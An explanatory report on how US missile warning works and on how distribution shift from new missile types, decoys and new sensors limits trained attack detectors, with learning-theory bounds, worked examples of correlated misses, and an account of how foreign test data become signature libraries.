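# Adversary adaptation, new missile types and decoys as distribution shift in attack detection

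## How missile warning works and where trained models fit in

Missile warning systems use satellites, radars and command centres to detect a launch, work out what is flying and where it will land, and tell a government in time for it to act. An intercontinental ballistic missile reaches its target in about half an hour at most, so software does much of the early sorting before any person sees the result.

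Some of that software can be a trained model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. For a missile detector, the examples come from past tests, past wartime launches and simulations. The kinds of cases in those examples, and how often each occurs, make up the model's training distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the distribution of the data the model receives in use. Missile warning is unusually exposed to this problem because adversaries build new types of missile, fly them in new ways, add decoys and hide their tests.

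Governments classify most details of how missile warning works. The fullest public account of US procedure comes from Strategic Instruction 534-16, which US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command responsible for US nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom of information request. Hayes (2026), the institute's director, quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Hayes cautions that a later instruction may have replaced 534-16 and that the military has probably modernised the computers, but judges that the basic design still holds.

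### From plume to warning

A missile is easiest to notice in its boost phase, the powered part of its flight, when its engines give off a hot plume. Infrared sensors in space pick up that heat against the background of the Earth. The established US warning satellites sit mainly in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each one constantly watches the same region, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

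The STRATCOM instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a real event, such as a launch, from noise and from the known satellite population. The noise includes the aurora, solar glare and interference, and the sensor or its operator may report a launch when the noise resembles one. Crews can trade the chance of detecting a real launch against the rate of these anomalous reports, but under the instruction's definitions they cannot reduce that rate to zero.

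A bright spot in a single image gives an operator little information, so software has to link spots in successive images into a track. According to GAO, a processor on board the newest US satellites is meant to search the raw images for possible missiles, form two-dimensional tracks, and convert them into a standard message for the ground. Each track records an object's position, its motion through the field of view and its brightness. With the older satellites, a control station at Buckley in Colorado combines the sensor data into event reports. Two satellites watching one launch from different angles give "stereo" coverage, which lets the software locate the missile in three dimensions.

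The next step is typing, which assigns a detected launch to a missile type or class. The crew or the software compares the launch's signature, the measurable pattern by which a sensor recognises an object, such as a plume's brightness over time, with a signature library of known missiles. Typing is the step most like the classification problems on which engineers normally train models, and also the step that a new missile most directly disrupts.

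The instruction defines event mistyping as a formal category of error. It occurs when the final report presents a theatre missile (one for use within a region) as a "Combined Early Warning" event, or the reverse. Censors removed most of the wording of the definition's two other parts. Because the definition applies to the final report, a crew that gets the type wrong at first can avoid the error by correcting it. The instruction requires crews to update an initial report when better information arrives, and to explain the cause of any known mistyping in a daily situation report. Hayes quotes the reason for these rules, which is that the type "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels." The released text gives no figure for how often mistyping happens.

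In the discrimination stage, analysts and software use features such as launch location and direction of flight to separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not. (Missile defence engineers also use "discrimination" for the different task of telling warheads from decoys.) A launch counts as a missile threat if it could endanger North America (including the area within 100 nautical miles of its coast), Hawaii, US forces, national security interests or allies. The notification stage then sends the result to command centres by computer link or voice.

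A missile heading for North America will eventually rise above the horizon of a ground-based radar. The instruction lists early warning radars at Clear in Alaska, Cape Cod in Massachusetts, Beale in California, Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in the United Kingdom, along with an older radar built to characterise attacks. Dual phenomenology is confirmation by two sensors that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a strict rule in the US system, under which an alert follows only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. However, the instruction lets a single sensor system or operator release a notification, so the rule probably governs when commanders treat a warning as confirmed, not when the first report goes out.

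The reports go to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command for aerospace warning. One of its supporting nodes, the Missile and Space Domain, correlates the reports, characterises the attack and makes a recommendation. Attack characterisation means estimating how many missiles are coming, of what kind, from where and at what targets. NORAD's commander then validates the event, assesses it and warns both governments. If missiles are labelled as the wrong type, the error reaches the commander, who will form a wrong picture of the attack even if the number of tracks is right.

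### Two standards of error

The same satellites and control station serve two warning systems with different tolerances. The Theater Event System warns forces in a region, such as US troops within range of short-range missiles. The Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system serves the president and other national leaders.

Theatre missiles arrive quickly, so theatre commanders have adopted a policy of "assured" warning. They want the fastest possible report and accept what the instruction calls "the increased likelihood of false event reports." In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile message, to guard against slips. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. For strategic warning, by contrast, the instruction allows "little room for error."

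A simple calculation shows why one detector can need two settings. Let p be the probability, given the sensor data, that a reported threat is real. Let F be the cost of a false report and M the cost of a missed attack. Reporting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent carries an expected cost of p × M. Reporting is the better choice whenever

p > F / (F + M).

In theatre warning, a false report may send soldiers to shelter for a few minutes, while a missed missile may kill them. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false report, a crew should report whenever the probability of a missile is above 1 per cent. In strategic warning, both errors could be disastrous, because a false report could contribute to a nuclear launch and a missed attack could destroy the means of responding. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely but the other more likely, so reducing both risks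 requires better evidence.

Dual phenomenology, the use of two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, gives some protection against false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that an infrared system and a radar each gave a false indication in one case out of a thousand, and that their errors were unrelated. Both would then err together in one case out of a million. This calculation covers only sensor faults. A harmless rocket produces a real plume and a real radar echo, so both sensors will correctly report it. The radar track helps by showing where the object is heading, but judging what the object is and what it means still depends on people and on typing (identifying the type of rocket or missile).

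The formula's second weakness, which matters more for trained models, is that it assumes p is accurate. A model can produce a confident probability for a missile unlike anything in its training data, and the crew will then apply even a carefully set threshold to an inaccurate probability.

### The satellites in late 2026

The sensors that feed this chain are changing. The first layer, the Defense Support Program, began with a launch in 1970 and grew to 23 satellites. They watched for Soviet missiles, detected theatre launches in Iraq in 1991, and picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

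That leaves the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) as the main layer in high orbit. Its sixth geosynchronous satellite, launched in August 2022, was the last of the series, according to Sodders in *SBIRS GEO-6 Launch Closes Out Two Decades of Progress in Missile Warning*, an article from the Space Force's acquisition command.

The replacement, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), is late. *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025) reported one delay. The first satellite was then scheduled to launch on United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket in May 2026, according to *Space Force Switches From ULA to SpaceX Rocket for Upcoming GPS Launch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Vulcan had a booster anomaly in February, and the Space Force grounded it for national security missions. *Vulcan grounding could impact multiple Space Force,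 NRO satellite launches* (Breaking Defense, 2026) listed the warning satellite among the payloads most likely to be delayed or moved to another rocket. In October the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX (SatNews, 2026, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*). Vulcan returned to flight on 15 November and had another anomaly (Jewett, 2026, *ULA Vulcan Rocket Suffers Anomaly During First Amazon Leo Launch*).

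The first Next-Gen OPIR satellite had evidently not flown by 9 November 2026, when WRGA's *Next Generation OPIR GEO*, an article that the manufacturer Lockheed Martin paid for, still described the system as under development. OutRocket's launch-tracking page *USSF-57* lists the flight for 2027.

The fourth layer consists of hundreds of cheaper satellites that the Space Development Agency, a Pentagon body founded in 2019, is putting into low orbit. Some are meant to track missiles (the Tracking Layer) and others to relay data (the Transport Layer). The agency wants them partly to help track hypersonic glide vehicles, which carry warheads and glide and manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere after a rocket releases them. GAO found that the agency overestimates how ready some of its technology is and gives the military commands too little insight into what it will deliver and when. The agency's fourth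 mission for Tranche 1, the first batch meant for operational use, was on the launch pad in October 2026 with 21 data relay satellites, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to make another attempt to launch 21 data satellites* (2026).

| Layer | Orbit | Size | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program | Geosynchronous | 23 satellites over its life | Retired in September 2026 |
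| SBIRS | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 10, counting sensors on host satellites | In service, series complete |
| Next-Gen OPIR | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 4 planned | First launch still to come |
| Tracking and Transport Layers | Low Earth orbit | 616 planned in Tranches 1 to 3 | Launches under way |

New sensors cause distribution shift for a trained model even when adversaries change nothing. The Defense Support Program recorded decades of launches with instruments that no longer operate. Next-Gen OPIR's sensors should be more sensitive than those of SBIRS. GAO lists separating a target from background clutter among the main difficulties of working in low orbit, because satellites there move so fast relative to the ground. The same missile will look different in each system's data. Engineers can correct for known differences between instruments, but the correction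 also needs testing.

Public comparisons with other countries give little detail. Saltini and colleagues write that the United States and Russia operate vast, decades-old systems that link hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space. China has a much simpler system and can adopt new technology faster because it has no Cold War hardware to retrofit. Their comparison covers nuclear command, control and communications as a whole. It does not rank the countries' warning satellites or radars, so it doesn't show whose detectors would work better against an unfamiliar missile.

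### What is known of machine learning in the chain

Missile warning has used automation for decades, mostly of older types. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe early warning systems as relying on rule-based AI, which identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. They add that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify. A rule-based system always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test.

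Rules can also depend on outdated data. If an engineer sets a brightness threshold by studying known missiles, a missile with an unfamiliar plume can defeat that threshold just as it can defeat a neural network. With rules, however, the engineer can usually find the one that failed.

Newer methods are already used in at least peripheral parts of the system. NORAD's Pathfinder tool combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Mishra and Reiner present it as an example of machine learning that helps operators assess threats faster. In its 2025 statement to Congress, STRATCOM promised to use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use. Under that policy, a trained model could still filter, label and rank what the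 human sees.

The Pentagon's most relevant public request came in September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software should combine video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. It should show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts should carry confidence scores and work whether an analyst takes part in each step, a human supervises, or the workflow is fully automated.

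The stated reason for the request is directly relevant to distribution shift. According to the solicitation, existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart, to track emerging threats and to "keep threat models current." In missile work, a threat model is an engineering description of a foreign missile, built from intelligence and used to simulate its flight and signature. The solicitation may use the term more loosely, but either way the Pentagon is publicly saying that its picture of foreign threats goes out of date faster than its current tools can update it. Peck does not connect the project with nuclear warning, and a request for proposals is not evidence that a working system exists.

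It is not publicly known whether the strategic warning chain uses a trained model to identify missile types today. Saltini and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that AI will fuse sensor data for strategic warning, reduce false positives and help to distinguish warheads from decoys. They also acknowledge that much of the system is classified and that they had to infer from incomplete information. If such a model is in use, its training data, error rates and behaviour on unfamiliar missiles are secret too. Changes to warning systems also need formal approval under strict configuration control, which would limit how fast anyone could alter the model.

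### No attack to learn from

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported on a public debate in Washington about AI in nuclear command, where the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued for using trained models in missile warning. Neither she nor her opponent, the defence analyst Paul Scharre, wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. With half an hour or less before impact, she argued, software that speeds up pattern recognition, classification and the calculation of flight paths gives the president more time to think.

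Scharre replied that nobody has the right data, asking, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" The only nuclear weapons ever used in war were dropped from propeller-driven aircraft in 1945. Scharre particularly feared a model that performs well throughout peacetime, so that its operators come to trust it, and then fails in the first real crisis, when conditions fall outside the range of its training data. By then the operators might have stopped checking its answers, a habit known as automation bias.

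Scharre also said that AI systems in general are terrible at adapting to novelty. That claim holds less well now that general-purpose models have improved a great deal, but the point about data does not depend on it.

Single launches are plentiful, however. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, and in recent wars hundreds have flown in a day. These events belong to the benign background, which is everything a warning system sees that is not a nuclear attack. A model can learn from them to find a plume and follow a track, and Mineiro's case is strong for those tasks. The missing examples are of the attack that strategic warning exists to detect, with many long-range missiles flying at once on wartime trajectories, perhaps with decoys and with some of the warning sensors already damaged.

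The imbalance between benign events and real attacks limits what testing can prove. If a model's true false alarm rate is r, the chance that it processes n independent benign events without a false alarm is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives r ≈ 3/n, so after 10,000 events without a false alarm, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, as long as future events resemble past ones. The same method cannot bound the rate of missed attacks, because there are no real attacks to test on, and more years without an attack do not change that.

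Engineers use simulation instead. In the WRGA article, Lockheed Martin's programme director says the company's models of Next-Gen OPIR simulate every phase of the mission from launch to detection in orbit, using "representative mission scenarios." Such scenarios can include thousands of attacks, but only with missiles and tactics that the defenders have already thought of.

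## What distribution shift does to an attack detector

An adversary can make operational data differ from training data by firing a missile that nobody thought to simulate, changing its mix of missiles or its launch locations, or altering the look of a missile that the defenders already know. Engineers can correct for some of these changes much more easily than for others.

### Four kinds of shift

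Let x stand for what the sensors measure about an event, such as its brightness over time, its acceleration and its launch point. Let y stand for the correct label, such as the missile's type. The training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of measurements and label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define shift in terms of this joint distribution, which they split into parts in two ways:

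P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y)

The better way to split the joint distribution P(x, y) depends on whether x causes y or y causes x. When the task is to identify a missile's type, the type determines the plume, much as a disease determines its symptoms, so P(x | y) is the natural quantity to study. When the task is to judge whether a ballistic missile threatens North America, the missile's position and velocity determine the answer, so it is more natural to study P(y | x).

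In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose most tracks in the training data begin at known missile fields, and an adversary starts launching from submarines in new waters. A given position and velocity still lead to the same impact point, so the correct rule has not changed. But the trained model only approximates that rule, and the approximation may be poor in regions where it had few examples.

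In prior shift, P(y) changes while each type looks the same. Long-range missiles are a tiny share of launches in peacetime and could be most of them in an attack. Suppose an intercontinental missile is 50 times as likely as any other rocket to produce a certain plume. If there is one such missile for every 1,000 other launches, a launch with that plume has about a 5 per cent chance of being an intercontinental missile. If there is one for every ten, the chance is about 83 per cent. An engineer can correct the model by putting in the new odds, but nobody knows in advance what they will be in a nuclear crisis.

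Concept shift is a change in the relationship between the label y and the measurements x. In identifying missile types, P(x | y) changes while P(y) does not, as when an adversary fits a known missile with a new motor that burns differently. A familiar plume can also come to indicate a different threat. One variant of the Soviet SS-9 missile carried an orbital warhead that could approach the United States from the south, according to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)*. If the variants looked alike during the boost phase, a model trained on the ordinary SS-9 would have identified the rocket correctly but predicted the wrong path.

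A class is new when its P(y) was zero in training and is above zero in use, as when an adversary first launches a new missile type. Formally this is an extreme prior shift, but adjusting the class priors cannot correct it, because the model never learned what the new type looks like. An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the types in its training data, so it has to label the new missile as one of them. Only a model with open-set recognition can output "none of the known classes".

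Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard concept shift as the hardest of the three standard kinds of distribution shift. When they wrote, they considered the problem impossible to solve if both parts of the joint distribution change together. A war could easily change both at once, with new missiles, a new mix and new launch areas on the same day.

### Drift and deliberate change

Some distribution shift is unintentional. On the early Defense Support Program satellites, the infrared detector gradually warmed, and targets faded into the sensor's own noise. Snow, cloud and the changing angle of the Sun also caused false reflections. Engineers partly handled these by changing the software and blanking out certain spots on the Earth. Formally, a fading sensor and a new rocket motor can be the same kind of shift, since both alter P(x | y).

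These shifts need different repairs, though. Hindy, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), using a trained model that steered a simulated aircraft along a runway. The model's mean squared error was 0.17 before any shift and 0.885 after they degraded the camera images. Replacing the camera brought the error back to 0.175, while general retraining brought it only to 0.549. At an unfamiliar airport, the error was 0.771. Retraining with extra weight on recent images cut it to 0.225, while replacing the camera hardly helped. A missile detector is a different machine, but its engineers would also need to find the cause of the error before choosing a repair.

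Drift of this kind usually leaves traces in everyday data, so crews have time to find it. But an opponent can hold back a change until the day of an attack. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that in spam filtering and fraud detection, adversaries keep adapting their data to what the classifier has learned, and can cause any kind of shift. Missile designers work much more slowly and within the limits of physics and cost. They may also know nothing about the model, which makes it harder to design a change that targets it precisely.

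An opponent's change can harm a detector's performance even if it was not meant to. Iraq's Al Hussayn missiles in 1991 shed booster fragments and manoeuvred because they were poorly designed. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, calculates that a single Patriot interceptor had a 9 to 25 per cent chance, possibly less, of destroying its target, far below the original estimates. This was a failure of interception rather than warning, but it shows how unintended features of an opponent's missile can make expectations based on tests wrong.

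Monitoring software can look for distribution shift while a detector is operating. Hindy and colleagues point out that the software needs several samples to establish that a distribution has changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge a monitor on its speed as well as its accuracy.

### A bound on error in a new domain

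Learning theory has a standard result on how badly a model can do when it moves to new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training setting the source domain, S, and the new setting the target domain, T. ("Target" here has nothing to do with a missile's target.) For a classifier h that gives yes-or-no answers,

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

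The first term is the error on data like the training data, which ordinary testing can measure. The second is half the divergence d between the domains. Two classifiers of the kind under study may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that kind can achieve across both domains. If λ is large, no classifier of that kind works well for both old and new missiles.

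To prove the bound, let h\* be the best joint classifier. In the new domain, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than in the old domain. In the old domain, h and h\* can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

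As an invented example, if the source error is 0.1 per cent, the divergence is 0.4 and λ is 1 per cent, the bound guarantees only that the new error is at most 21.1 per cent. In the worst case, two classifiers agree on every old missile and disagree on every new one, and the old data cannot show which is right. The divergence is then 2, half of it is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100 per cent.

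Engineers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data by training another classifier to tell old examples from new ones. Estimation adds a further term to the bound:

4 × √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, v is the VC dimension (a measure of how complicated the classifiers can be), and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For quite simple classifiers with v = 10, at 95 per cent confidence, this term is about 1.6 with 1,000 examples from each domain, which is larger than any possible error. With 100,000 examples from each domain, it is about 0.2. Large neural networks generally have far higher VC dimensions.

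Before an unfamiliar missile flies, m is zero, so the defenders cannot estimate the divergence. They cannot calculate λ either, because it depends on correct labels from the new domain. They can substitute simulated launches, but the bound then applies to the simulated missile. The bound also limits only the average error over independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an opponent who chooses the contents of a raid is not drawing at random.

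A model can also fail when the measured divergence is small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points evenly spaced at small steps along a line. The training set uses every second point, all labelled 0, and the new data use the points in between, all labelled 1. A simple threshold could label either set perfectly. Without labels, the two sets look almost identical, yet a model trained on the first mislabels nearly all of the second. If each step is one hundredth of the line, the measured distance is 0.01 and the error is at least 99 per cent.

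The example is artificial, since real missiles do not alternate with harmless rockets, but the theorems behind it are general. Without labelled examples from the new domain, neither similar-looking data nor the existence of a good joint classifier is enough to guarantee success, even if the correct label for each measurement never changes. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* reaches the related conclusion that guarantees under covariate shift require strong prior knowledge or impractically large samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a newer approach that lets a learner reject the new data when it cannot guarantee low error, though it still needs a sample of those data to decide.

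### Why reweighting old data fails

Importance weighting is the classic correction for shift. It gives each training example a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in training:

w(x, y) = P_use(x, y) / P_train(x, y)

If a known missile type makes up 10 per cent of the training data and an analyst expects it to make up 40 per cent of a raid, each of its examples gets a weight of 4 for missile type. The method suits cases in which the archive contains the relevant examples but not in the proportions expected in a raid.

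For a new type, the denominator is zero and the archive has no examples to weight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that in this case the weighted training objective is always lower than the true expected loss. The objective omits losses outside the range of the training data, so a developer who trusts it will think the model is safer than it is. The analysis covers classes with subclasses missing from the training data. A new missile type is such a subclass for a detector whose only labels are "missile" and "not a missile".

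Fang and colleagues illustrate the problem with points of two colours in a grid of four squares, where the training data cover only the two squares on the left. The weighted model does well on the whole grid with one arrangement of colours and fails completely with another. Their improved method handles both arrangements, but it uses one labelled example from every square, including the two absent from training. Applying it to a new missile type would therefore mean observing that type first.

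Partial overlap between the training data and the new data also causes problems. *Mandoline* (2021) reports that when only a few training examples fall within the range of the new data, a standard method of estimating weights gives those few enormous weights. This reduces the effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)² / Σw². If ten of 1,000 examples have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the set carries about as much information as 39 equally weighted examples. In some of the *Mandoline* tests, the corrected estimate was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

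*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) discusses evidence that importance weights have little effect once a large neural network fits its training data perfectly, and shows that a different loss function can restore their effect. Changing the loss function helps with missile types that are too rare in the training data, but not with types that are absent from it.

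### A raid with one unfamiliar type

Recall is the share of real missiles that a detector reports. A detector might have a recall of 99.9 per cent on known missile types and 70 per cent on a new type, and face a raid of 1,000 missiles, of which 200 are the new type. These figures are invented because the real ones are secret.

| | Missiles | Recall | Expected detections | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
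| Known types | 800 | 99.9% | 799.2 | 0.8 |
| New type | 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| Whole raid | 1,000 | 93.92% | 939.2 | 60.8 |

A raid of only known types would produce one expected miss. The mixed raid produces about 61, nearly all from the new type. Perfecting the detector on known missiles would prevent less than one expected miss. To bring overall recall back to 99 per cent, the developers would have to raise recall on the new type to 95.4 per cent.

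Importance weighting leaves out errors on types that are absent from the old data. For the same raid, a weighted test on that data would count only the 0.8 misses among known types and give an error rate of 0.08 per cent, when the true rate is 6.08 per cent.

A government whose software missed 61 out of 1,000 missiles would still recognise that it was under attack. Its attack characterisation would be less accurate, especially if the adversary had assigned its newest missiles to command centres or warning radars. The detector might miss a small attack entirely if most of the missiles were the new type.

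### Misses that happen together

Two raids can have the same expected number of misses but very different chances that the detector misses every missile. If the detector has a 30 per cent chance of missing each new missile and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it misses ten out of ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But missiles of one type have similar motors and plumes, so if the detector misses one because its model is wrong about such plumes, it will probably miss the others too. Suppose instead that there is a 70 per cent chance that the detector recognises every missile of the new type and a 30 per cent chance that it recognises none. The expected number of misses in ten is still three, but the chance of missing all ten is now 30 per cent.

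Reality probably lies between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for any two missiles, the variance in the number of misses among n missiles is

n × 0.3 × 0.7 × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the detector's misses on the 200 new missiles are independent of each other, the range within two standard deviations of the average is roughly 47 to 73 misses. A correlation of only 0.1 between misses widens it to about 1 to 119.

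Correlation also weakens testing. With the same correlation of 0.1, 200 simulated launches of one missile type provide about as much information as ten independent launches. If all 200 come from a single threat model that contains a mistake, they may provide almost no information about the real missile.

Missile defence analysts call this problem common-mode failure. In Wilkening's model, failing to track a warhead or mistaking it for a decoy defeats every shot at that warhead. To have an 80 per cent chance of stopping all of ten warheads, a defence must therefore have at least a 97.8 per cent chance of correctly detecting, tracking and classifying each one, however many interceptors it fires. Wilkening still treats different warheads as independent of each other. An unfamiliar missile type weakens that assumption, because one mistake can affect every missile of that type.

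A fault shared by many units can stay hidden through several successful tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a battery problem that reportedly caused one US interceptor test to fail. The problem apparently affected every interceptor of two types, but it had not appeared in earlier tests under easier conditions.

Adding radar helps because it does not depend on the plume. The benefit shrinks if engineers trained the infrared and radar software on simulations from the same mistaken threat model. Wilkening gives a similar warning about layered defence. Two layers that each stop 97 per cent of warheads together stop about 99.9 per cent, but only if they rarely fail for the same reason, and there are few ways to test that under realistic wartime conditions.

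### Learned classifiers and physical thresholds

The main alternative to a learned classifier is a threshold on physical quantities, such as a rule that raises an alert when a source is bright enough and accelerates fast enough. Weiner and Rocklin explain in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* that this way of separating a signal from noise is well understood because engineers can model the statistics of both.

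A threshold on brightness and speed will still flag a new missile that is brighter and faster than any known one. A learned classifier is not guaranteed to do so unless its designers build in that guarantee. It may combine dozens of features, and it could miss an unusually bright plume with an unfamiliar flicker.

The history of the Defense Support Program supports relying on physics for detection. The Air Force designed the satellites primarily to detect Soviet missiles leaving fixed silos, according to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 3)*, yet they detected Iraq's much smaller theatre missiles in 1991. The satellites detect heat, which new and old missiles both give off. Engineers had modified them over the years to detect a wider range of heat sources, so the original design only partly explains their success.

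Thresholds can also cause correlated misses. If a missile type's plume is too dim or its burn too short to meet the threshold, the system will miss every missile of that type. Wilkening notes that a defence with little information about warhead and decoy signatures may have to set its threshold very low, which lets more decoys pass as warheads. A brightness threshold also does little to identify the missile.

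| Change | Learned classifier | Physical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: launches from new areas | Errors rise where training examples were few | Little effect unless the background or viewing angle weakens the signal |
| Prior shift: long-range missiles become common | Probabilities are wrong until someone corrects the odds | Detection rate stays the same, but an alarm means something different |
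| Concept shift: a known missile has a new plume | May mistype or miss it, even if the plume is brighter | Misses it only if the signal falls below the line |
| New class: an unknown missile type | Gives it an old name or misses it | Detects it if it is bright and fast enough, but cannot name it |
| Ageing sensor | Errors rise as the data stop resembling the training data | Misses increase as signals sink into noise |

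There appears to be no public test of a learned missile detector against physical thresholds on the same launches, so these comparisons are based on how the two methods work. They favour using a threshold to raise the alert and a learned model to suggest the missile's type. The crew would then at least be alerted to an unfamiliar missile if it was bright enough to cross the threshold, even if the model mislabelled it.

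## How foreign missile tests become signature libraries

A model can learn to identify a missile type only if someone has already recorded what that type looks like. For foreign missiles, most of that record comes from watching flight tests. At first the United States did this poorly, missing practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the 1950s, including the first tests of an intercontinental missile, according to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020).

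Coverage then grew quickly. US agencies intercepted signals from four Soviet intercontinental missile flights in 1958 and 15 in 1959, according to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*. In 1978 they recorded 1,045 Soviet missile launches, including 108 of intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles.

No government has published an entry from its signature library. Declassified histories describe the early steps in building one quite fully, but the account of the later steps is partly inference.

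### Advance notice and collection

Collectors need advance notice of a test because the flight is short and ships and aircraft take time to get into position. In the United States, that notice comes from the Defense Special Missile and Aerospace Center (DEFSMAC), which the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency set up in 1964. It relies partly on intercepted communications that suggest a launch is coming. *Intelligence Center Tracks Missile Launches Worldwide 24/7* (Richelson, 2014) describes how DEFSMAC alerts the collectors, tells them what to gather and reports on the event for up to 72 hours afterwards. Before DEFSMAC existed, officials often received more reports about a launch than there had been collectors, and some contradicted each other.

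The crew of the USS McMorris had only 15 to 20 minutes' notice to position the ship and prepare to record, according to a veteran's account from the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association. A tape lasted about 15 minutes, so a crew that started recording too early risked having to change tapes during re-entry.

*Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) explains that analysts need several types of sensor because no single type can provide all the information they want about a missile.

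The RC-135S Cobra Ball is an aircraft that collects optical and electronic data on ballistic missiles. The U.S. Air Force has three (U.S. Air Force, *RC-135S COBRA BALL*). They carry infrared sensors and a tracking radar, record missile signatures during boost and re-entry, and can deploy anywhere in the world within 24 hours (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *RC-135S Cobra Ball*). In April 2022 they took part in a mission to watch a Russian intercontinental missile test (The War Zone, *RC-135 Jets Flew Unprecedented Russian ICBM Test Spy Mission*, 2022).

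Cobra Dane is a large fixed radar in Alaska. Its primary mission is to collect "radar metric and signature data" on foreign missiles above the atmosphere and early in re-entry (U.S. Space Force's *COBRA DANE Radar*, 2020). Metric data describe an object's position and motion, while signature data describe its radar echo. The Air Force plans to start fielding a digital replacement for the radar's analogue equipment in 2030 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cobra Dane*). Engineers may then need to adjust older recordings before combining them with new ones.

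Cobra King is a pair of radars on the ship USNS Howard O. Lorenzen. The S-band radar searches large volumes of space and tracks many objects, and the X-band radar collects high-resolution data on selected ones. Testers checked the system against satellites, two US intercontinental missile launches and balloon-borne calibration spheres, according to *Cobra King*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). A sphere of known size returns a predictable echo, so engineers can measure other echoes against it.

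The ship's predecessor, Cobra Judy, completed 558 missions in about 31 years, roughly 18 a year. A programme manager quoted in the U.S. Army's *SMDC History* called its data critical to developing "shoot-down algorithms" for missile defence. So software developers relied on such recordings long before the current interest in AI.

Telemetry stations intercept the measurements that a test missile radios to its own engineers. A ground station can receive them only while the missile is above the station's horizon, so its location determines how much of the flight it can record. According to the National Security Agency's history of the years up to 2003, the number of major ground sites had fallen significantly since the 1980s, while the growing number of countries launching missiles strained the remaining collectors.

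Infrared satellites observe the plume from above, both to warn of a launch and to measure the foreign missile in detail for technical intelligence. Richelson lists Buckley, the ground station that also serves the warning satellites, among the sites that DEFSMAC may alert. The satellites' recordings are probably the best training data for a warning model, because the same kind of sensor would observe a real attack.

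### Reconstructing the flight

Once the engines stop, a missile above the atmosphere moves almost entirely under gravity. An analyst can therefore use a few minutes of radar tracking to calculate its position and velocity at burnout and project its path to the impact point. Reconstructing the powered part of the flight is harder, because thrust and changing mass continuously alter the missile's path.

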